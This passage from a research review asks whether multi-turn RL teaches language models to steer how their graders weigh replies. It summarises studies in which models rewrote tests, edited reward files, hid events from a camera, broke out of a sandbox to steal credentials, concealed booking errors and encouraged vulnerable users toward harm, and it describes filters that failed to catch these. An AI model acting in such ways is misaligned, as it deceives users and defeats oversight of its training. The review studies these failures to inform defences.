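This is strong evidence for premise 3, that training credits early output with later rewards, because the two methods differed only in how they assigned that credit. The experiment's design almost guarantees the other premises, because the grader runs tests that the model has just written, those tests set the weights, and trivial code handles some inputs but not others. The model's tests were also somewhat narrow from the start, so training had something to reinforce.

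A chat assistant would have a harder time learning to steer its grading. Nobody asks it to write the grading criteria, so it would have to discover during training that sympathy moves weight from accuracy to warmth. The shift might also be only a fifth of the total weight instead of all of it, and the reply that causes it may score worse at the time. The experiment's starting policy was also unusual, because Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Otherwise, it would have had little left to learn. They believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training.

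### Blocking the camera

To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a grid world, usually four by four, in which an agent can push two boxes. A hole sits in the bottom left corner, and a camera points along the bottom row toward it. The episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole, or after 50 steps at most. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so the true reward adds 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

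An agent that does the job as intended earns a little under 1 point. If it first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can get both boxes into the hole and earn nearly 2, but its true reward falls slightly below zero.

The grid is small enough to calculate the best behaviour for an agent that looks any chosen number of steps ahead. An agent that considers only the next step has no reason to walk toward a box, so Farquhar and colleagues added an approval score for each action, reflecting how well an agent that does the job properly could do from the resulting position. With accurate approval scores, the one-step agent pushed in a single box. As agents looked further ahead, they became more likely to block the camera.

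Neural-network agents showed the same pattern. Over ten trials of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning converged on blocking the camera, and MONA converged on pushing in one box.

In another test, Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned the trick in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch, so MONA can remove the trick as well as prevent an agent from learning it. However, the approval score also directly favoured the intended behaviour. Myopic training might not remove an existing steering habit as cleanly unless the reward also favoured better openings.

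A harder version of the grid had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead training could optimize for reward without the agent learning the trick. Steering in a conversation would be at the easy end of this range, since optimizing one turn ahead is enough.

The camera experiments support premise 3 in a setting where researchers can vary the horizon precisely. They provide little evidence about the other premises, because the agent writes no text and changes no weights. The agent hides an event from the camera and collects the same kind of reward twice. This is closer to the input tampering that Everitt and colleagues describe.

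### Rewriting the grader

In the test-writing experiment, the model had to produce part of the grader. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) studied whether a model would alter its reward without being asked to produce any of the grader. They trained models on a curriculum of tasks whose rewards were easy to game. According to the summary in *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), the behaviour generalised from sycophancy to much more serious forms of gaming. In the most serious cases, models edited files that defined their reward.

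Such tampering occurred in fewer than one per cent of trials, and retraining did not eliminate it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed this experiment with other evidence on reward hacking, which means earning high reward in ways the designers would not want. They rate the evidence that models do this as "weakly plausible", partly because the rates are low and nobody has confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions.

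The experiment bears on premise 5, that the policy produces the relevant behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Training on mild gaming can apparently lead a model to try something more serious. But *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that actual training did not use the files the models edited, so the edits brought no reward and the experiment doesn't show training reinforcing them. Editing a file is also conspicuous, and ordinary conversation never requires it, whereas a chat policy routinely writes sympathetic openings.

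In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small open models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems of medium and high difficulty. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test added 3. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, and training rewarded these edits, though the prompt didn't instruct the models to make them.

Both models rewrote the tests from the first training step, but at first this mostly failed because their own code couldn't pass the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, they mainly attempted honest solutions but seldom succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements so that any code would pass, and this soon became their main behavior. The pattern appeared in both models across five random seeds.

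Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to cheating because honest work earned too little reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly. The smaller model, which solved fewer, still returned to cheating. They also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to cheating sooner.

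This supports premise 5, since the models produced the behaviour without prompting and training amplified it. It also fits premise 4, that the policy scores higher on some reward components than on others. If the result carries over to conversation, steering is most likely where the policy struggles to improve its weak component, for example when users ask hard factual questions and the model is already good at sounding kind. However, the experiment had no earlier turn. Each output contained both the solution and the changed tests, so no credit had to pass from one reply to another.

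Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that learning to hack rewards can lead a model to other misbehaviour, including deception and sabotage. They gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards and trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

Qi, Wright and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at the same company, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments in which they knew it could cheat. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run without serious efforts to prevent reward hacking.

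In simulated tests, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack. The trained model's written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score. The model appeared aligned in tests where there was no clear grader and misbehaviour would earn no reward, and Qi and colleagues warn that the problem would be very hard to recognise in normal evaluations.

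Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model sought reward beyond the current episode. Steering could still happen within one episode, because each conversation is one episode when a chat policy is trained on whole conversations. The model also tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on building bioweapons, so its reward seeking affected what it wrote as well as the systems it attacked. But it adapted its answer to the grader's criteria rather than changing the criteria.

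The study supports premise 5 for stronger models, at least after training that repeatedly rewards cheating. It doesn't test premise 2, that ordinary text from the policy moves the reward weights. Tampering with a reward function requires a model to recognise the grader as a target, which steering the reward weights does not.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that the activity targeted systems that evaluate OpenAI's models. The incident shows that capable agents can reach the systems that grade them, but these agents used stolen credentials and software flaws, not conversation.

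*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement may not reduce steering, because tests for cheating check for broken rules, and a sympathetic opening doesn't break any.

### Shaping the next grader

A model can also change its grader without editing any files, if the grader learns from the model's replies. Hahm and colleagues demonstrate this alignment tampering with a harmless habit, mentioning AI. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either good replies that mentioned AI or poor replies that didn't.

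They then used standard preference training. The model wrote four replies to each of 5,120 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst replies to each prompt became a preference pair. Only the winning reply mentioned AI in 41 per cent of the pairs, and only the losing reply did in 0.12 per cent.

When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time, so it wasn't biased toward the word. Human raters also favoured the replies that mentioned AI because those replies were better. But the preference labels didn't include the reasons for the choices, and the reward model trained on them scored the version with "AI" higher in 77 per cent of closely matched pairs. When Hahm and colleagues trained the original policy against this reward model, the share of its replies that mentioned AI rose from 19 per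 cent to nearly 100.

They repeated the experiment with nine less harmless traits, including claims that one sex is superior, promotion of brands such as Tesla, and statements in favour of the model's own survival. This time they sampled up to 16 replies and kept the highest-scoring one, rather than training the policy further. This selection made all nine traits more common.

The changed grader doesn't explain all of the increase in mentions of AI. Hahm and colleagues also selected replies with four outside reward models that preferred replies without the word "AI" to matched replies with it, and mentions of AI still became more common. The policy's good replies contained the word, so any grader that rewarded quality would favour replies containing it.

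To isolate the effect of the grader, they used reward models fitted to the skewed preference data to train two other models that had no link between quality and the word. At the checkpoints that won most often against the starting models, the share of replies mentioning AI had risen from 10 to 21 per cent in one model and from 11 to 15 per cent in the other. The policy therefore did influence its grader, but much less than the headline result suggests.

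In alignment tampering, a model's replies in one training round change the parameters of the reward model that scores its replies in the next, whereas steering happens within one conversation and can leave those parameters unchanged.

The two could still reinforce each other through feedback tampering, in which the next gate learns from emotional conversations to give warmth more weight. This could happen even if raters don't value warmth. If a policy's most helpful answers are also its warmest, raters may choose them because they help, but the labels would fit a preference for warmth just as well.

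Common defences worked only partly. Hahm and colleagues tried three reward models designed to resist reward hacking. With one, nearly all replies still ended up mentioning AI. The other two held the share to 59 and 67 per cent, but the policies improved much less. Retraining the reward model on fresh replies suppressed these mentions by the fifth round, but quality again improved more slowly.

These results support a broad version of premise 2, because the policy's own text changed what the grader rewarded. They don't support premise 3. No reply in the first round earned credit for its effect on the next reward model, and the researchers introduced the link between quality and the word "AI" themselves. When they removed that link, selecting from 16 replies no longer made the word more common. When replies that mentioned AI were only slightly better, the same selection raised the share of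 such replies from 11 to 33 per cent. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether standard training produces such links on its own.

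## What multi-turn training against users and reward models has produced

A chat assistant in training can affect its later ratings only through what it writes. Its writing can change the user, who then judges later replies differently, or it can change how a grader reads a later reply while the user stays the same. Suppose the assistant's emotional opening upsets the dismissed employee. The employee may then want comfort more than an exact figure for notice pay, and rate a comforting answer higher. If the employee stays calm, a judge model could still treat the conversation as emotional because of the opening, and give the comforting answer the same higher rating.

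If earlier turns have changed the user, the new reward weights may describe the user correctly, and any fault lies in having upset the user, but the weights are wrong if only the grader's reading of the user has changed. It is hard to tell which has happened when one language model both plays the user and rates the replies, as in one version that Naous and colleagues tested. Published training runs give good evidence that policies learn to influence simulated users, but very little evidence about whether they learn to change a grader's reading.

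### Advice that changes how the user feels

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users. In the environment they call action-advice, an early reply can change what the user does, which then affects the rating of the next reply. A conversation goes like this:

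1. The user asks about something risky, such as trying online bingo to unwind after work. Other versions involve smoking, overspending or neglecting medication.
2. The assistant gives advice, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predicts how the user would rate it from 1 to 10.
3. GPT-4o-mini also estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the environment draws the outcome at random from that estimate.
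4. The simulated user tells the assistant what they decided and how it felt. Users who go ahead have a good experience.
5. The assistant replies again, and GPT-4o-mini rates this second reply.

The rater's instructions are to score only the latest reply, and they describe the user as emotional and likely to rate by feeling. A rater that follows these instructions won't carry over its opinion of the first reply, but the first reply can still affect the second rating by changing what the user did and how the user feels about it.

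Training then credits the first reply with the second rating. Williams and colleagues used an iterated form of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual examples labeled good or bad instead of from pairs. In each round, they averaged the ratings within each conversation, then used the top sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. The update made every reply in the good conversations more likely.

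Suppose, with invented ratings, that a user gives a frank warning about gambling a 7, stays away from the bingo site, and gives the next reply a 6, for an average of 6.5. In another conversation, the user gives a reply that leaves out the risks a 6, but then plays, enjoys it and gives the next reply a 9, for an average of 7.5. The second conversation is more likely to reach the top sixteenth of conversations, so training reinforces leaving out the risks, even though the user rated that reply lower than the warning.

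The policy learned to leave out the negative consequences, and simulated users became much more likely to take the harmful action. Williams and colleagues measured users' actions directly from the environment's record, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and it also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

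The result shows that training can teach an assistant to change what a user does when the change leads to better ratings, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the second rating. Encouraging replies may also have scored better immediately, since the rater's instructions say that the user hates replies that refuse to engage. Williams and colleagues did not run a myopic version for comparison, although Farquhar and colleagues did with the test-writing model.

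It is also unclear whether any reward weights moved. A user who has enjoyed an evening of bingo might add two points to whatever the assistant writes next, which would be a reward offset. The user might instead care less about caution and more about enthusiasm, which would be a weight shift. The published results fit both explanations because the rater gives only a single number. An instruction to rate by feeling makes an offset seem more likely.

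Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is unrealistic, because harmful choices do not reliably make people feel good and rate their assistant more highly. They aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where influence should in theory be more worthwhile. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns. They attribute this to their training method, so the result is weak evidence of what a better method would produce in long conversations.

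### Failed bookings

In another environment, booking-assistance, the user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to give poor ratings when the assistant mentions the error. The policy learned to avoid mentioning it by claiming that the booking had succeeded, continuing to ask for details as if nothing had failed, or casting doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

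The false claim inflates a component score by hiding a fact that should have lowered the rating, but it leaves the weights alone. Casting doubt on the trip is closer to steering the weights. A completed booking hardly matters to someone who no longer wants to travel, so a policy that can't book gains if the user loses interest. However, Williams and colleagues do not report whether users who heard these doubts gave up their plans or rated later replies more highly. Users may simply find a remark about the weather more pleasant to read than an error message.

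A policy trained only on action-advice also lied consistently about bookings when the researchers moved it to this environment. It had learned to keep unwelcome facts from users, and this behavior carried over to the new task.

### Finding out who is rating

Most real users would not reward an assistant for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues tested what happens when only a few would. They used simulated therapy-style conversations in which the assistant writes a single reply. Notes at the start of each conversation described the user's character. Some users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the simulator gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habit. The others were independent and preferred to be discouraged. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving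 everyone else appropriate advice.

Follow-up experiments, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, removed or changed these notes. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the policy learned to use that. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent with the others. When the opening messages contained only faint clues, the policy struggled to tell the groups apart in one turn but did so easily in two.

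An early exchange can therefore raise a later rating by showing the policy what the user prefers, without changing those preferences or how a grader reads the reply. A good clarifying question works the same way, although here the policy used the answer to harm the user. A log of such a conversation could easily look like steering, because a high score follows an exploratory first turn.

Targeting is also relevant to the main weakness of action-advice. Williams and colleagues suggest that a policy could learn which users are likely to enjoy a harmful choice in the short term and encourage only those users. That seems plausible, but they tested targeting only in the therapy conversations, so they have not shown the two effects together.

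They also had a policy trained on the therapy conversations write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user and rarely contained openly harmful aims. Searching the reasoning for plans to raise ratings would have missed most of the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues call all these behaviors "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users, such as changes to their values. In their view, the policy exploits flaws in how users rate and does not modify the users' reward functions, though they accept that the mathematics could describe it either way. Their view fits the false bookings and the therapy conversations well. Action-advice is a more borderline case, because the user has done something new and feels differently by the time they rate the second reply.

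### What filtering let through

An outside observer can often tell that a user has rewarded a bad reply. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each update. They tried filtering with a plain yes-or-no question, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

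In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to turn users away from booking instead. Williams and colleagues had given the filter the hidden tool results and told it that concealing an error was deceptive, but that did not help much. In action-advice, many of the conversations that passed the filter still ended with the user taking the harmful action.

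Filtering failed differently in the therapy and political conversations, where it removed most of the harmful examples, but the policy still became harmful after training on the borderline cases that remained. Mixing in ordinary safety data didn't help much either, even at up to 75 per cent of the training data.

A filter for harmful replies works best when the harm is visible in the text. It did badly when each reply looked acceptable but what the user did next was harmful. A sympathetic opening that shifts reward weights would be even harder to detect.

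### A reward model that reads the policy's earlier replies

Researchers have done little work on reward hacking in multi-turn training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (May 2026) lists it as future work and suggests that the problem may be worse over long interactions, where a model can exploit the reward through a sequence of actions instead of a single shortcut.

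*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, October 2026) describes a multi-turn training run for clinical counselling. The policy was the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each conversation started from a logged exchange between a counsellor and a patient. The policy wrote a reply, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash wrote the patient's next message, and the policy answered again, for up to four replies. A reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists scored each reply given the whole conversation so far. The reward was the mean of these scores, and every reply in the conversation received the same advantage.

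The policy could have learned to steer in this run, because the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies and training credited the first reply for the scores of the next three. The first reply could also affect those scores by changing how the simulated patient responded.

Baldo and colleagues had some reason to hope that multi-turn training would reduce exploitation. In an earlier run that trained single replies to logged conversation histories, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. In a multi-turn run, the reward model's input would include the policy's own earlier replies, so it might give repetitive ones a lower score.

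Single-turn and multi-turn training gave similar results. Baldo and colleagues evaluated both with MindEval, a benchmark in which one model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counselling from 1 to 6. In single-turn training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and fell to 3.37 by the end, while the reward model's score kept rising. In multi-turn training, the MindEval score also rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy was clearly exploiting the reward model, but Baldo and colleagues did not measure how much each quality counted toward the reward, so the curves don't show whether steering contributed.

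### Penalties that change during training

Their method for reducing this exploitation, Dynalize, also provides some evidence about what the policy was doing. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent samples with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour and writes a description of each. At most one new description joins the list of active penalties at a time, after a check that it doesn't duplicate an existing one. A smaller model then checks every sample against the list, and the reward becomes

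R = reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties triggered)

A penalty stays on the list until no sampled reply triggers it. In multi-turn training, each penalty applies at most once per conversation, so a policy that asks too many questions in all four replies is penalized no more than a policy that does so in only one.

With these penalties, MindEval scores stayed high throughout multi-turn training. In the single-turn version, they peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80, both higher than without penalties. The average reward model score late in training was slightly lower with the penalties, at 0.92 instead of 1.00, as we would expect if some of the unpenalised policy's score came from bad habits.

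The multi-turn run produced 13 penalties, and at least five closely resemble penalties from the single-turn run:

| Multi-turn training | Single-turn training |
|---|---|
| Several questions in one reply | Several questions in one reply |
| A question that offers two interpretations to choose from | A menu of either-or options |
| Retelling details the patient has already given | Long restatements before a question |
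| Commentary on where the conversation is going | Commentary on the conversation or the patient's style |
| Heavy hedging around a simple question | Hedged or qualified questions |

The single-turn run used logged histories, so steering could not have produced the habits seen in it. Those habits must have raised the score of the reply that contained them. They probably did the same in multi-turn training, so we don't need steering to explain them there.

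Some of the other multi-turn penalties look more suspicious. Two target unearned or inflated praise for the patient, and another targets needless reassurance before a change of subject. Praise might make the simulated patient more cheerful, or lead the reward model to put more weight on warmth in later replies. But a similar habit, praising the patient's insight as "useful", appeared in another single-turn run with a retrained reward model. Praise can therefore increase reward immediately, although it might also increase it later in a conversation.

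The list of penalties doesn't rule out steering either. Under the published instructions, GLM 5.2 must describe flaws that a judge can recognise in a single reply, without comparing it with others. A pleasant opening doesn't fit that description if it is harmless in itself and only changes how later turns are scored. The similar benchmark curves suggest that steering did not hurt performance much, but this is weak evidence because the multi-turn run also spread credit more thinly.

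Exploitation persisted after the reward model was retrained. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new preference pairs from the single-turn run, each with a good reply that triggered no penalties and one that triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so pairs and fitted the reward model again. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained against it alone showed the same rise and fall in benchmark scores, and the penalties discovered with the new model were mostly different from the original ones.

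### Exploiting a simulated user

A policy can also gain reward by influencing the user, even when no text can sway the grader. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for tasks such as travel booking and order support, in conversations of up to 50 turns. The grader computes the reward by comparing the database with the state it should be in once the task is complete. It does not read the conversation, so a persuasive reply cannot raise the reward for a wrong database.

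The agent still depends on the user for information. A language model plays the user and reveals the user's goal during the conversation. If certain phrasings reliably get extra hints from that model, the agent can complete more tasks without getting better at helping anyone else.

Zeng and colleagues trained two agents from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user. They set the simulated user's temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.1 for one agent and 1.0 for the other. The user was highly predictable at 0.1 and more varied at 1.0. The agent trained with the predictable user earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents with GPT-4.1 as the user. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable user improved until about training step 600 or 700 and then declined sharply, though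 its performance with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. The agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved with GPT-4.1, and eventually overtook the other agent.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to exploit its simulated user. The curves are consistent with that explanation, but also with ordinary overfitting, in which the agent gets used to one model's phrasing and misunderstands another's. Counting how often the agent obtained hints that an ordinary question would not have produced could help separate the two. Either way, the training reward overstated how well the agent would work with other users, even though the reward used an objective check of the database.

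Training simulated users to be more realistic can make them less so if realism is measured poorly. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. When the reward came from a language-model judge that compared the model's replies with the real ones, the judge's scores rose steadily, but human annotators never preferred the trained model's replies to the real ones. They had preferred the untrained model's replies 36.5 per cent of the time. The trained model had become wordy and too accommodating. An assistant could probably influence such a user more easily than a real person, so experiments with such users could overstate the danger.

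### Reactions from real users

Ratings from real users would avoid the problem of unrealistic simulators. Williams and colleagues note that these ratings are also free for developers to collect and fit the commercial aim of keeping users satisfied, but argue that they are easier to exploit than ratings from paid annotators. A policy usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But it can learn a great deal about a user during a conversation and adapt to that person's weaknesses. The same risk arises when annotators talk to the model themselves before rating it.

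Some developers already train models on user reactions in live products. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, a 2025 method by Han and colleagues in which a reward model learns from production traffic to predict whether a user will react positively. RLUF improved results in live use, but it also created pressure toward reward hacking, which developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

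With a reward model like this, the two routes can operate at different stages. During training, the reward model predicts the user's reaction, so the policy can exploit any mistaken link between the conversation's tone and a positive reaction. After deployment, the policy can change how real users feel, which allows feedback tampering if the next reward model learns from their reactions.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes* proposes predicting several named user behaviours over different time horizons instead of a single positive reaction. This should make it easier for developers to see which behaviour a policy is exploiting and penalize the policy for it. But predicting what users will do several turns later also credits an early reply for those turns, as the predicted returns of Jiang and colleagues do.

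Evidence of harm from training on real reactions is mostly circumstantial. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. Chai Research, the company behind one of these platforms, had published a method for training chatbots to keep users engaged. Williams and colleagues found that screenshots from one case resembled the behaviour in their experiments. They suggest that engagement training could have caused the chatbot's behaviour in that case, but the screenshots don't show whether it would have behaved differently without that training.

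## What sycophancy studies show about steering

Sycophancy can look like reward-weight steering, because in both cases truth seems to count for less once a conversation has taken a certain turn. Suppose the dismissed employee asks how many weeks of notice pay the employer owes, and a grader gives accuracy and agreement with the user a constant weight of 0.5 each. If the employee has no view, every answer gets a neutral 0.5 for agreement, so only accuracy separates a correct answer from a wrong one. If the employee has already said, mistakenly, that it must be twelve weeks, agreement separates them too. With invented scores, the totals are:

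| What the user has said | Reply | Accuracy | Agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | Twelve weeks | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| "It must be twelve" | Correct answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| "It must be twelve" | Twelve weeks | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |

The wrong answer now scores higher than the correct one, although the weights haven't changed. This is easy to mistake for a weight shift because correcting the answer also means disagreeing with the user. The correction raises accuracy by 0.6 but lowers the total reward by 0.10. Attributing the whole change to accuracy would give an implicit accuracy weight of about −0.17, when the true weight is 0.5.

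Some graders may give more weight to agreement once a user has taken a position, but ordinary sycophancy usually still isn't steering. The user supplied the view, so no earlier reply from the policy moved the weights, and the policy can get the reward for agreeing in a single reply. Training that scores single replies to logged histories rules out steering but can still teach sycophancy.

### How raters and reward models trade truth against agreement

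Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the source of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of replies that human raters had compared. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression predicted the raters' choices from a weighted sum of these features. It got 71.3 per cent of new choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

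Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which reply raters preferred. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful replies. The regression gives each feature one weight for the whole dataset, so it can't show whether truthfulness matters less to raters when the user has an opinion.

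Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on replies to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, although they were not the users who held the misconceptions. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 candidates.

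To get a less sycophantic reward model for comparison, Sharma and colleagues left the original model's parameters unchanged and added a short exchange before each conversation, in which a user asks for truthful answers and the assistant acknowledges the request. When each version picked the best of up to 32 sampled replies, the version with the added exchange consistently picked less sycophantic ones. The exchange can't have just raised or lowered every reply's reward by the same amount, because that wouldn't have changed which reply was picked.

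The exchange may have made the reward model give more weight to truth and less to agreement, or truthful replies may have scored higher because they now followed an instruction. The researchers wrote both lines and always used them together, so the result doesn't show what effect the assistant's line could have alone. It is still some of the better evidence that two early turns can change how a real reward model weighs truth against agreement.

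*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines the human data with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim is valid. Across three preference datasets, preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure to agree varied with the validity of the claim, the user's openness, the subject and how annotators worked. A reward model fitted to such data could therefore learn a weight on agreement that depends on the conversation. This dependence would often be sensible, since a user who is right deserves agreement, but a policy could also exploit it.

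### When training amplifies agreement

A reward model that sometimes prefers agreement doesn't always make an assistant more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of several replies, assistants repeated users' mistakes less often, but reinforcement learning with the same reward model made them do so more often as training went on.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition that decides the direction. They consider a history x in which the user has signalled a false belief. A(x, y) is 1 if reply y endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training maximises the reward r while a penalty keeps the policy close to the original one, π₀, and the ideal result is

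π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here β measures how hard training pushes toward high reward, and Z is the average of exp(β r) over the original policy's replies. The rate of agreement then changes by

Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the original policy, p is that policy's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(β r) over its agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average over its other replies. Training therefore amplifies sycophancy at x exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Over a whole set of such histories, sycophancy rises exactly when the average of Cov(A, exp(β r)) / Z is positive. If the original policy never agrees with the false belief, p is zero and there is nothing to amplify.

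When training is weak, comparing average rewards is enough to predict whether agreement will rise or fall. Stronger training gives more influence to rare replies with very high scores. Suppose a policy agrees 30 per cent of the time, and every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.5, and the tenth scores 3. Agreement has the lower average, 0.75, so at β = 0.1 its rate falls slightly, to 29.5 per cent. At β = 1, m₁ is 3.49 and m₀ is 2.72, so the rate rises to about 36 per cent.

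Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that prevents the increase. It subtracts (1/β) log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of every agreeing reply whenever that amount is positive. In the example, a deduction of 0.25 would hold the rate at 30 per cent. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

To measure how often reward models favour agreement, researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of factual questions. In each question, the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of samples made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the rest, as the theory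 predicts.

In this theory, x can be a long conversation, but it stays fixed while the policy chooses a reply. Steering instead depends on how the reward available after one history compares with the reward available after another that the policy could have brought about. A policy could gain reward by agreeing with every opinion users state and still have no reward incentive to ask users for their opinions.

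### Users who keep pushing

Most multi-turn studies of sycophancy test models that have finished training against a user who repeatedly disagrees. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a benchmark of 500 scripted five-turn conversations. It measures the average turn at which a model first abandons the position it should hold. In the debate conversations, the user just says four times that they disagree. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, abandoned its position almost immediately, with an average of 0.83, while OpenAI's o3-mini kept its position nearly to the end, with an average of 4.97.

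Hong and colleagues found mixed results when they compared six assistant models with the corresponding base models. Five of the assistant models gave way sooner when users defended stereotypes, but four held out longer when users insisted on a factual error. The researchers still conclude that training a model to be an assistant amplifies sycophancy.

Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025), in *TRUTH DECAY*, asked three models multiple-choice questions, then followed up with one, three or seven biased comments. When the comments gave negative feedback on its answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29 per cent after one comment, 6 per cent after three and 5 per cent after seven. The questions came from a ten-option test, where guessing would score about 10 per cent. The last two scores are below that, so the comments seem to have driven the model away from correct answers as well as making it less sure. All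 three models were small or already dated at the time.

Fixed scripts underestimate the problem. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had Claude Sonnet 5 play a mistaken user who adapts each challenge to the model's last reply, for up to 25 turns. They counted a collapse when the model asserted the user's false claim or stereotype as a general truth in its own voice. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the adaptive user produced collapses on 50 per cent of factual questions within five turns, compared with 20 per cent for the fixed SYCON-Bench script. The collapse rates for four commercial models were:

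| Model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
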